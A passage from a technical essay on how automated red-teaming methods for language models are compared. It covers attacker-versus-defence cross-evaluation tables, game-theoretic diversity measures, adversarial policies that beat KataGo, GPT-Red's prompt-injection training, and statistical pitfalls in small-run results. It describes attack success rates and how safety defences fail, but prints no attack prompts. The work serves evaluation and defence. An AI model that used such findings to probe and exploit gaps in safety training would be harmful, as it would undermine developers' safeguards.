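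This measure mixes agents in the wrong way for red-teaming. Together, GFN, Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming score −22.5 points against S-GFN, the same as GFN alone, because the best mixture leaves the other two out. A developer who had all three attackers would train one model on all their prompts. In the earlier example of three attackers in a cycle, choosing at random between the defence built from A and the one built from B lets through half of C's prompts on average, while one model trained on A's and B's prompts stops them all. The gamescape doesn't include that model because it contains only averages of agents that have already been tested.

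Effective diversity measures variety within a single population:

$$d(P) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, \max(A_{ij}, 0),$$

where $p$ is the Nash mixture of the population's own table, with the weights spread as evenly as possible. It adds up how strongly the agents in that mixture beat one another. Rock, paper and scissors each have a weight of one third and there are three wins of 1, so the total is 1/3. If each beat the next by only 0.2, it would be about 0.07. The intention is to count only differences that matter to the outcome; the paper says its authors have no interest in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways".

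If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight in the mixture, which leaves it no one to beat, so effective diversity is zero. S-GFN and Active Attacks each beat every rival, so every square table discussed so far scores zero. That is a reasonable score for the population, because the variety these two papers claim is inside one attacker, where a measure of differences between agents can't detect it. But the score would be zero whether the winner had found every fault in the victim or only slightly more than some poor rivals.

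An effective diversity of zero also does not mean that the losers can be discarded. Suppose the winner spreads its prompts evenly over modes 1 to 8, while a rival puts 90% of its prompts in modes 1 and 2 and the rest in mode 9. The winner gets 75% of its prompts past the rival's defence, and the rival gets 10% past the winner's. Effective diversity is zero, but a developer who discards the rival leaves mode 9 undefended.

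Weak agents can be useful in games, according to Perez Nieves and colleagues, because they can handle niche tasks or serve as stepping stones to stronger agents. They write that the developers of a StarCraft program found that fixing agents' weaknesses helped more than building on their strengths. They also describe a game with a fourth strategy that beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.4 each. The training method that Balduzzi and colleagues designed to increase effective diversity never finds this strategy, because it trains each agent only against opponents the agent already beats or ties with. For rock, those opponents are rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against them and the fourth strategy averages only 0.4, so training leaves rock unchanged. The same happens with paper and scissors.

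### Partly observed cycles

The empirical gamescape describes only the agents in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues contrast it with a functional gamescape, which would include every agent that could play the game and which nobody can compute. An agent that appears dominated could always be part of a cycle that the table shows only in part. Somebody who has seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper is better, because the cycle appears only when scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore write that "it is impossible to draw strong conclusions" about the whole game from a finite population without further assumptions about its structure. They compare this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent can't know the value of places it has never been.

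A small example shows that the same caution applies to attackers. Attacker D puts 70% of its prompts in mode 1, 10% in mode 2 and 20% in mode 3. Attacker W puts 10% in mode 1 and 90% in mode 2. A new attacker, N, puts 60% in mode 1 and 40% in mode 4. Every prompt works on the victim before training, and training against an attacker closes exactly the modes that attacker used.

| Attacker | D's defence | W's defence | N's defence |
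|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| W | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| N | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Before N joins the population, D beats W without letting anything past its defence, and effective diversity is zero. After N joins, D still beats W, but W beats N and N beats D. W, which had looked like the loser, is now in a cycle with D, and effective diversity rises to about 0.05.

D found both of W's modes, and adding N does not change that. A claim that one attacker's discoveries include another's concerns only those two attackers, so in this model it stays true however many newcomers are added. But D loses its place at the top of the table, and its defence turns out to have left something open. The model is itself one of the "further assumptions", because it specifies exactly what fine-tuning closes.

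### Training a new opponent

One way to get beyond the agents in a table is to train another agent specifically to beat them. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made this into a general procedure called policy-space response oracles, where a policy is a complete way of playing:

1. Give each player one starting policy, normally random play.
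2. Play the policies against each other and put the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, for instance the Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table, play the missing matches and go back to step 3.

The "oracle" is the training in step 4, which produces an approximate best response to the mixture. If both players start with rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the new table is all paper, so the next response is scissors, which could not have been found by analyzing a table that contained only rock and paper. The mixture then becomes a third of each, nothing beats it, and the procedure stops.

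Several older methods differ only in how they weight the opponents in step 3. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest opponent, fictitious play weights all opponents equally, and double oracle uses the weights from the Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues worried that policies trained only against an equilibrium would fail against opponents outside it, so they gave every old policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

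Researchers can use the same step as a test by freezing a population, training a new opponent against it, and measuring how much the opponent wins. Exploitability is the gain available to a perfect best response. They can compute it exactly in a small card game, but in larger games they have to rely on whatever opponent they manage to train, which gives only a lower bound. If the new opponent wins, the population has a weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out because the training may have been too short.

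Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, pointed out that exploitability can also blame the wrong player. Suppose player 1 has rock, paper and scissors and player 2 has only rock. Player 1's best choice from this table is paper, which a free opponent could beat with scissors, so both players look equally exploitable. Yet player 1 has everything it needs. Their measure, population effectivity, lets the opponent search all possible policies and asks how well the best mixture of the population holds up:

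$$\text{PE} = \min_{\pi'} \max_{\alpha} \sum_k \alpha_k\, \phi(\pi_k, \pi').$$

Here $\phi(\pi_k, \pi')$ is the result of the population's policy $\pi_k$ against the opponent $\pi'$, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. Player 1 scores 0 and player 2 scores −1.

A population's minimum score over all opponents is impractical to compute in large games, so Liu and colleagues approximated it with search-based opponents of increasing strength. The estimate depended heavily on the search. In one test game, the same population, trained with their full method, scored 0.41 against the weakest searcher and −0.12 against the strongest.

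A cross-evaluation table has no row for a best response, which here would be an S-GFN attacker trained from the start against the S-GFN defence. Active Attacks comes closer because it trains against repaired victim models, but one more round against the finished defence would be a far harder test than any of the six rows in its table.

### Overfitting to training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also built a grid whose purpose was to expose a fault in training. They trained two agents together in a simple first-person game, repeated the whole run with different random seeds, and then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every other run. They call the result a joint policy correlation matrix. The diagonal holds partners that learned together. Off the diagonal are partners that trained the same way but had never met. If $\bar D$ and $\bar O$ are the average scores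 on and off the diagonal, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In laser tag, where agents score by tagging each other with a beam, the losses were severe.

| Map | Same run | Different runs | Reported loss | Reported loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

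The printed averages for the middle map give 60.7%, and 13.1% with the new method, so at least one number in that row must be wrong. The new method is a parallel version of response oracles in which each agent learns against a mixture of other agents at several levels. With three levels instead of ten, the loss on the last map was 24.6%. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, independent agents lost only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because they did not need to coordinate.

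The laser tag agents would have looked competent if scored on the diagonal alone, but they had learned to deal with only one partner. Red-teaming has a similar problem, since an attacker may learn the quirks of one victim and a defence may learn the phrasing of one attacker.

The same design would make a useful table for a single red-teaming method, with no need for rival methods. An evaluator would train the attacker three times with different seeds, build a defence from each run, and test every run's prompts on every defence. If prompts from one run regularly get past the defence built from another, no single run finds everything the method can find. Yun and colleagues already repeat everything with three seeds, so they may have most of the data this table needs. The spread in their PPO results suggests that one run in three settled on a fault the others missed, and the table would have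 shown directly whether it did.

### Go programs and their adversaries

The most striking best responses come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the adversary query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary had no access to the network's weights and could make only legal moves.

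Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing each move without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, which blocked this strategy, and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all of 1,048 games against the repaired program without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still beat the unrepaired program 72% of the time.

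Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet both lose to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle that spans an enormous range of skill. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become steadily less cyclic as players improve, and results from tournaments among strong programs seemed to support this. But nobody had entered a player like these adversaries in those tournaments, and an ordinary ranking would have given little reason to include one, since a player that loses to amateurs seems safe to leave out.

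Go should be a favourable setting for building a defence, because programs play far better than people and the attacker can only place stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to train on positions from the ring attack, which KataGo's developer had already begun doing. Versions trained this way never lost to the original adversary. The second was the team's own training process, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, a new adversary attacked KataGo, and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third was to replace the type of neural network, to test whether the old type caused the vulnerability.

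In each case new adversaries broke through. These are some of the results for the first two defences:

| Defended program | New adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new kind of attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
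| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

The fresh adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues print a grid of all the adversaries against all the versions of KataGo from the nine rounds, much like a cross-evaluation table. When searching at least 16 positions per move, each version typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final version beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, but a fresh adversary still won four out of five games against it. The grid was correct about every match it included, but someone who read only the final version's column would have thought the defence was nearly complete.

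Iterated training helped somewhat. The fresh adversary won less often against the final version when that version searched more deeply, and at high search the repaired programs lost less often than the original. But the repairs generalised badly. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People see these variations as one trick and can explain the defence to a beginner, but for KataGo they are several failure modes, because training on one left others open. The number of faults an attacker has covered therefore depends on how well the repaired model generalises, as it did with the language models that responded differently to the same training prompts.

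The 81% may not carry over to language models, because KataGo must always find a good move, whereas a language model can refuse, and refusals may generalise more easily across variations of a request. The order of events does carry over, however. A defence looked strong against every adversary in the table until one more was trained against it, with a small fraction of the compute used for the defence.

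### Training against many defenders

GPT-Red applies this kind of population training to language models. When Wallace and colleagues first trained it with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it learned to probe a model for its particular weaknesses. In one experiment, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found on one defender often failed against the other eight.

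This resembles the joint policy correlation matrix, but failure to transfer means something different here. In laser tag, poor results with unfamiliar players exposed a defect in the agents. For GPT-Red, they are evidence of variety, because an attacker with a single all-purpose trick would have succeeded everywhere. Because it has a single victim, a cross-evaluation table can't distinguish an attacker that knows many faults from one that has worked out the faults of that particular model.

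Wallace and colleagues also compared successive versions of the attacker with successive versions of a defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of the defenders, old and new, so there was little sign of the cycling that worries game researchers. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against defenders it had not trained against. The attackers in most cross-evaluation tables are trained this way, against a single fixed defender.

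GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, let through fewer than 4% of attempts in a prompt-injection exercise where GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attack. This is a harder test than replaying old prompts. GPT-5.6 also resisted more than half of the attacks in every group that its developers had held out of its training, and 89% in the best case. However, the attacker and defender came from the same training programme, as they did in KataGo's nine rounds. The Go results suggest that an attacker with a different history that was trained against GPT-5.6 would be more informative than another version of GPT-Red.

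### Where the comparison with games breaks down

In Go, either program can take either side, so the mirrored cells for two programs add up to 100%. An attacker writes prompts and the defence built from it answers them, so their mirrored cells need not add up to 100%. Subtracting one mirrored cell from the other produces the kind of matrix that gamescapes and the Hodge decomposition require, but it treats an attacker and its defence as a single player. Balduzzi and colleagues restrict their theory to symmetric games for this reason. They leave out coevolution, in which two different populations such as predators and prey adapt to each other, because its results are much harder to analyse.

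Coevolution is the better model for red-teaming, with defences as the candidates and attackers as the tests. In *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning* (2001), Ficici and Pollack brought the concept of Pareto dominance from multi-objective optimisation to this field. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This comparison requires no subtraction or averaging across tests.

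By this standard, the S-GFN defence dominates the GFN and Rainbow Teaming defences. It does not quite dominate the Jailbreak-R1 defence, because it lets through about three more of Jailbreak-R1's prompts. A strict rule of dominance therefore needs some allowance for noise.

The attackers can also be sorted by treating each one as a test, which a defence passes if it keeps that attacker's success rate below a threshold, say 5%. If every defence that passes one test also passes another, the two tests can be placed on a single scale of difficulty. If one defence passes only the first test and another passes only the second, the tests measure different things. The number of independent dimensions in the table is the smallest number of scales needed to include every test.

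With a 5% pass mark, only the S-GFN defence passes the test that uses S-GFN's attacks. The S-GFN and GFN defences both pass GFN's test, and all four defences pass the remaining two. These results fit on one scale, as do the results at 1%. At 0.5% a second dimension appears, entirely because of the three prompts from Jailbreak-R1.

In the Qwen grid from Yun and colleagues, the GFlowNet and PPO defences each stop their own attacker but let through many of the other's prompts. Neither attacker is simply a harder test than the other, so the grid has at least two dimensions, which fits the different subjects of the attackers' printed prompts. PPO ranks above the GFlowNet on this victim, and effective diversity is zero because Active Attacks beats them both. Neither result shows that the two attackers found different faults, which a developer would want to know. The count of dimensions still includes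 only those that some attacker in the table can detect.

Response oracles also work when the two sides are different kinds of things. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, have a language model write code for both training environments (mazes, obstacle courses and city streets) and the policies that try to solve them. After each round, they test every policy in every environment, put the success rates in a table and compute the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. The language model then writes several new environments, and they add the one in which that mixture does worst to the collection.

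Keeping old policies helped. The newest policy tended to fail in earlier environments, while the mixture kept its performance across all of them. In a town not used to train the driving policies, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the newest policy 62%, and a policy picked at random from the collection 13%. These are averages over only two runs.

Sygkounas and colleagues do not average their main results over runs because each run generates its own environments, so success rates from different runs are measured on different tests. Red-teaming tables have a similar problem. S-GFN and Active Attacks each have a near-perfect column, but the columns are in separate tables with different sets of other attackers. Comparing them would require testing both defences against both sets of attackers.

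COvolve also restricts its environments to ones that a policy could solve, because no policy would learn anything from an impossible maze. Red-teaming needs a similar restriction to exclude harmless questions that the judge counts as attacks. Defenders have a loophole too, since a model can refuse every request. This is equivalent to always forcing a tie in a game. Balduzzi and colleagues note that if players could do that, finding an equilibrium would be trivial, although the rest of the game would be as rich as before.

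Games and language models differ most in how much a single loss matters. A Go program that loses one game in a hundred is still superb, and its rating will reflect that. A language model with one open failure mode may be in serious trouble, because anyone who finds the fault can exploit it repeatedly and tell others about it. Population effectivity is therefore closer to what a developer needs to measure than any average, since it assumes an opponent who searches everywhere and attacks the weakest spot. However, it also lets the defender respond with a mixture of defences. A mixture in which one defence out of ten has a serious fault would score well, even though an attacker who could try a prompt ten times would have about a 65% chance of reaching the faulty one.

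## What a small table can support statistically

The comparisons so far have ignored variation between training runs. Each printed success rate is an average over three runs, and in many cells the runs differ so much that the average is not close to any of them. Three runs are enough to support the claim that Active Attacks beats the GFlowNet, but not the 400-fold improvement reported in the Active Attacks abstract.

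### Where the error comes from

A cell's value would change if the attacker wrote another 1,024 prompts, if the victim answered the same prompts again, or if the researchers used a different judge or repeated the training with new random seeds. The choice of attackers and victims also matters, since nobody picks them at random.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives each source of error its own variance and divides it by the number of times the experiment averages over that source. For one cell of a cross-evaluation table, a simplified version is

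$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{Rnk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J},$$

with $R$ training runs, $n$ prompts per run, $k$ replies per prompt and $J$ judges. Yun and colleagues have $R = 3$, $n = 1{,}024$, $k = 5$ and $J = 1$. Writing more prompts shrinks only the two middle terms.

Averaging more than five replies per question adds little precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. In that example, averaging five replies instead of using one removes 53% of the variance, and no number of replies could remove more than 67%.

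The judge can matter much more. Messing had three judges score 141 prompt-and-reply pairs from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a value that still depended on the judge. The main tables in both red-teaming studies use a single judge, so nobody can estimate from them how much variance the choice of judge adds.

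### Why a thousand prompts do not replace a second run

Yun and colleagues report that, for the Gemma victim, the defence built from in-context learning has a defence rate of 33.33 ± 47.14 against PPO with novelty. Only 100, 0 and 0 fit these numbers as the results of three runs, so every PPO prompt got through in two runs and none did in the other. The undefended victim has almost the same numbers, which means that PPO never learned to attack Gemma in the run where no prompts got through.

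The 47.14 also shows that *Active Attacks* divides by the number of runs when calculating its deviations. The squared differences from the mean add up to 6,667, and dividing by three before taking the square root gives 47.14. The usual estimate of how much future runs will vary divides by one less than the number of runs, which gives 57.74. Kwon and colleagues use this estimate in *Stable-GFlowNet*, where they report 0.33 ± 0.58 unique GFN attacks against the S-GFN defence. That fits counts of 1, 0 and 0 only when the divisor is two. The deviations in *Active Attacks* therefore need to be multiplied by 1.22 before they are compared with those in *Stable-GFlowNet*.

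PPO's 32.10% against the GFlowNet defence on Qwen has the same problem. The printed deviation of 45.39 fits results of 96.3%, 0% and 0%. PPO also failed almost completely against the untouched Qwen in one run. So one run failed against both models, one worked only against the untouched model, and one worked almost equally well against both. If the team had trained PPO only once and sampled 3,072 prompts, they would have reported either 0% or about 96%, with a counting error of less than one percentage point.

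Prompts from one run are like questions about the same passage in a reading test, where a reader who misunderstands the passage gets several questions wrong. For such tests, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each group of questions. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The correction is far larger for red-teaming. Active Attacks had a 31.28% success rate against the GFlowNet defence on Qwen. If all 3,072 prompts were independent, the standard error of that rate would be 0.84 percentage points. Based on the spread between runs, it is 18 points, about 21 times as large. For estimating the success rate of another run, the 3,072 prompts provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

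### Cells that share an attacker or a defence

One failed run can affect much of a table. PPO's failed run on Qwen appears in its results against the untouched victim and against the defences built from in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning. Each of these three results has a mean defence rate of about 34% and a deviation of about 47.

The failure probably affected the PPO defence too, since the researchers trained that defence on PPO's prompts. REINFORCE's success rate against the PPO defence on Qwen fits runs of 0%, 0% and 72%. The 72% may have come from a defence trained on the failed run's prompts, but the printed averages aren't enough to confirm this.

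The 36 cells for each victim in one run depend on only six attackers and six fine-tuned models. If Active Attacks happens to have a good run, it wins all five of its pairings, so a reader who counts these as five independent wins will be much too confident.

Shared parts can also make a comparison more precise. Two defences tested against S-GFN face the same prompts, so an evaluator can compare their scores prompt by prompt, which largely cancels out the difficulty of each prompt. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions. It doesn't work for the two mirrored cells that the papers emphasise, because they share neither prompts nor a defence.

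### The 400-fold ratio

The 0.07% in the denominator of the *Active Attacks* ratio represents only two successful prompts. Its reported deviation of 0.09 is consistent with 2, 0 and 0 successes in the three runs, so both prompts came from the same run.

Even if the prompts are independent, an exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.008% to 0.24% of 3,072 prompts. If the 31.28% is held fixed, the ratio could be from about 130 to 4,000. The similar ratio of 750 in *Stable-GFlowNet* is based on a single successful prompt, and the same calculation gives a range from about 120 to 27,000.

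Judge errors can also distort the ratio between two cells. Under the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for these errors, a defence that stops every attack still has a measured attack success rate equal to the judge's false-positive rate. One false positive in every 1,500 replies would produce the whole 0.07%. The true ratio would then be infinite, while the difference between the two cells would still be about 31 percentage points.

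That difference still depends on the larger cell, which has a printed deviation of 25.52 over three runs. The paper doesn't report the individual results, but the mean and deviation restrict them quite tightly. The best run must have had a success rate between 62% and 68%. The other two could both have been around 13%, or one could have been around 31% and the other zero.

The standard interval for the mean of a few measurements is the t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from those same measurements. With three runs, it extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. For Qwen, it runs from −46% to 109%, which includes every possible success rate.

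### The same direction on four victims

The other three victims strengthen the case. Here are both cells for all four victims, as attack success rates in per cent with the reported deviations.

| Victim | Active Attacks against GFlowNet defence | 95% t-interval | GFlowNet against Active Attacks defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.28 ± 25.52 | −46 to 109 | 0.07 ± 0.09 |
| Llama | 23.80 ± 7.15 | 2 to 46 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
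| Gemma | 26.17 ± 37.01 | −86 to 139 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral | 31.32 ± 19.41 | −28 to 90 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

Only the Llama interval excludes zero. All four differences have the same sign, but that would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence on its own. Their sizes are more convincing, because four differences of 24 to 31 points are unlikely to arise by chance.

Yun and colleagues also average each cell over the four victims. Active Attacks has an average success rate of 28.14% against the GFlowNet defence, with a deviation of 4.05 between runs, which gives a t-interval from 16% to 40%. That interval may be too narrow, because a good run on one victim may have happened to coincide with a poor one on another. An interval based on the spread within each victim avoids this problem and goes from roughly 5% to 51%. Both intervals are only approximate because the results are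 so skewed, but they are well above the GFlowNet's average of 0.24% against the Active Attacks defence.

The direction of the difference is therefore fairly secure when averaged over these victim models, but its size is not. The direction also varies more between runs than the averages suggest. On Gemma, the result for Active Attacks against the GFlowNet defence is consistent with success rates of 78.5%, 0% and 0% in the three runs. The GFlowNet's success rate against the Active Attacks defence was between about 0.5% and 0.8% in all three, so the GFlowNet scored higher in two of them, though by less than one percentage point. A developer who trained Active Attacks once on Gemma would probably have concluded that it found nothing the GFlowNet had missed.

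S-GFN's success rate against the GFN defence is 22.53%, with a deviation of 7.91 and a t-interval from 3% to 42%. The interval narrowly excludes zero, but with only one victim there is no evidence about how much the result would vary between victims.

### Zeros and ceilings

The standard formula for the error of a percentage multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so at 0% the error bar is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals from this formula are unreliable more generally with small samples. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses an adjusted formula that remains sensible near 0% and 100%.

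If an attacker has no successes in 1,024 prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,024 prompts would produce no successes about 5% of the time. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses it to work out which claims a clean result can support. By Kaur's method, a clean result on 1,024 prompts favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 170 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by less than 2 to 1.

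The 0.3% limit applies to one trained attacker and one trained defence, not to the method in general. It holds even if the attacker repeats itself, because each prompt is still a fresh draw from the same model. On Llama, the GFlowNet had no successes against the Active Attacks defence in three runs. At the same 95% level, that result is compatible with up to 63% of future runs producing a successful attack.

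Perfect scores also make the best defences impossible to compare. The Active Attacks defence on Llama stopped all the sampled prompts from all six attackers in every run, so a better defence could only tie with it. Differences near 100% are easy to overlook, because defence rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost identical even though ten times as many attacks succeed against the weaker defence.

Error bars near 100% can include impossible values too. The Active Attacks defence on Qwen has a rate of 97.10 ± 4.10 against PPO, which extends above 100%. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns against this in its checklist for authors, which is reproduced in *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of audio models. NeurIPS also asks authors to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Kwon and colleagues label the ± values in one of their tables as variances, but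 the 1.53 in an entry of 6.33 ± 1.53 unique attacks only makes sense as the standard deviation of three whole numbers, such as 5, 6 and 8.

### Rankings and chance cycles

Below Active Attacks, which always comes first, the order of REINFORCE, PPO with novelty and the GFlowNet changes from victim to victim.

| Victim | Order by head-to-head results |
|---|---|
| Qwen | PPO, GFlowNet, REINFORCE |
| Llama | GFlowNet, REINFORCE, PPO |
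| Gemma | GFlowNet, PPO, REINFORCE |
| Mistral | GFlowNet, then PPO and REINFORCE tied |

The victims might really differ, but variation between runs alone could explain the results. On Qwen, PPO beats the GFlowNet by 12 percentage points, but the standard error of that margin is about 38 points if the two cells are treated as independent.

Noise can also turn a consistent order into a cycle. On Qwen, PPO beats the GFlowNet and the GFlowNet beats REINFORCE, so a REINFORCE win over PPO would have completed a cycle. PPO beat REINFORCE by 10 points, with a standard error of about 41, so another set of runs could easily have reversed that result. Someone might then have looked for an explanation of the cycle in the attackers' strategies.

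Kendall and Babington Smith worked out how many cycles to expect by chance in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940). They studied judges who compare items two at a time and sometimes contradict themselves. Coin flips make a trio cyclic a quarter of the time, and there are $\binom{n}{3}$ ways of choosing three from $n$ items, so the expected number of cycles is

$$\frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{3}.$$

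If coin flips decided each pairwise comparison, four attackers would produce one three-way cycle on average, and six would produce five. One cycle in a table the size of the one in *Stable-GFlowNet* would therefore not be evidence of anything. The absence of cycles would not be either, since coin flips produce a completely consistent order of four attackers 37.5% of the time.

For six attackers the figure is only 2.2%, so the consistent orders in *Active Attacks* rule out pure chance. We learn little from this, because the two weakest attackers were always going to rank at the bottom.

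Researchers who evaluate game-playing agents have calculated how much data a reliable ranking needs. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, study α-Rank, a method that ranks strategies by following which changes of strategy would benefit a player. It needs to know only which of two results is better whenever one player changes strategy and the others don't. They prove that every such comparison comes out right with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of independent observations per cell is greater than

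$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest true difference between two results being compared, $|S|$ is the number of cells, $K$ is the number of players, and the payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$. A 6 by 6 red-teaming table has 36 cells and two players, the attacker and the defender. Shifting the success rates to a range of −0.5 to 0.5 makes $M$ equal to 0.5. At 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 1,600 observations per cell if the smallest difference is 10 percentage points, and about 160,000 if it is one point. With 1,024 observations per cell, the guarantee holds only if every difference is at least 12.5 points.

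The theorem covers the worst case, and real tables usually need less data. But the theorem requires independent observations. For ranking training methods, each full training run counts as one observation, and neither study has more than three runs.

Rowland and colleagues also propose a procedure that needs fewer samples, which keeps sampling a pair of cells until their confidence intervals no longer overlap and then moves on. It would never finish if two cells were exactly equal, as PPO and REINFORCE may be on Mistral, where each completely fails against the other's defence. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, instead choose the next cell by how much it is likely to reveal about the ranking. In the *Active Attacks* grid, either approach would use new runs on PPO long before in-context learning.

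### Who chooses the attackers

Repeating the runs doesn't correct for a choice of attackers that favours one side. The team that proposes a method also picks its rivals, decides how carefully to tune them and chooses when to stop training, and it normally knows its own method best. The comparison can therefore be biased even if the team is honest and all the error bars are correct for the attackers in the table.

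Trying several versions of a method and reporting only the best tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose a team tests five equally good versions with three runs each, and the standard error is 18 points, as it is for Active Attacks on Qwen. If the errors are roughly normal, the best of the five will on average look 21 points better than it is. Nothing in either paper suggests that this happened, but selecting the best version this way could easily produce a 31% success rate with three runs. A team can avoid the problem by choosing its version on one set of runs and reporting results from a new set.

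Averaging over more conditions also reduces how much a score can gain from a favourable choice of configuration. In Messing's benchmark experiments, a better-designed pipeline reduced this possible gain by about 43%.

One simple check is to drop each rival from the table in turn and see whether the result holds. Active Attacks passes because it beats each rival separately. The check can't show how it would do against a rival left out of the table. An outside team could choose the rivals, or each rival's developers could submit a tuned version, which would have tested Jailbreak-R1 more fairly.

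### A better analysis

A sound analysis chooses one main comparison before training. Yun and colleagues have 15 pairs of attackers on each of four victims, which makes 60 comparisons. If no two attackers differed, about three of the 60 would still be significant at the 5% level. The team could choose Active Attacks against the GFlowNet as the main comparison, averaged over four named victims, and treat the rest as exploratory.

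Researchers should also state how large a difference would matter. This is especially important for the low cell in a claim of asymmetric dominance, because finding no significant number of successes does not establish that the true rate is low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which check whether a result lies within limits fixed in advance. If an attack counts as failing when its success rate is below 1%, the GFlowNet's 0.65% against the Active Attacks defence on Gemma meets that standard, but only narrowly after allowing for variation between runs.

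The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and so has no true difference to find. A red team could do the same by treating two runs of one attacker as if they were rival methods. With PPO on Gemma, the successful run would very probably have beaten the defence built from the failed run, while the failed run would have beaten nothing, so one run would have appeared to dominate the other even though both used the same method.

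Error bars should be calculated by resampling whole runs with all their cells, because resampling individual prompts would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. But three runs are too few for resampling. With results of 78.5%, 0% and 0%, a random draw of three runs with replacement contains only zeros 30% of the time. Arawjo (2026) warns against resampled intervals below 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and provides software that reports no statistics below 15.

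More runs are feasible, at least at this scale. If the spread on Qwen is typical, 12 runs would give an interval of about 20 points either side of the mean, and 40 runs would give about 10. Yun and colleagues report that one run of Active Attacks on Qwen takes just under 24 hours. Twelve runs each of Active Attacks and the GFlowNet would take a little over three weeks on one GPU, not counting the tests. Testing every run against every other, as in the laser tag grid, would produce nine results from three runs without training more attackers, and help distinguish lucky attackers from weak defences.

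A statistical model can then use the whole table at once. In a report for the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalised linear mixed models, which combine fixed effects for things of direct interest with random effects for things that vary from sample to sample. For a cross-evaluation table on one victim, the model could be

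$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = \mu + \alpha_i + \delta_j + \gamma_{ij} + u_{ir} + w_{js} + q_p.$$

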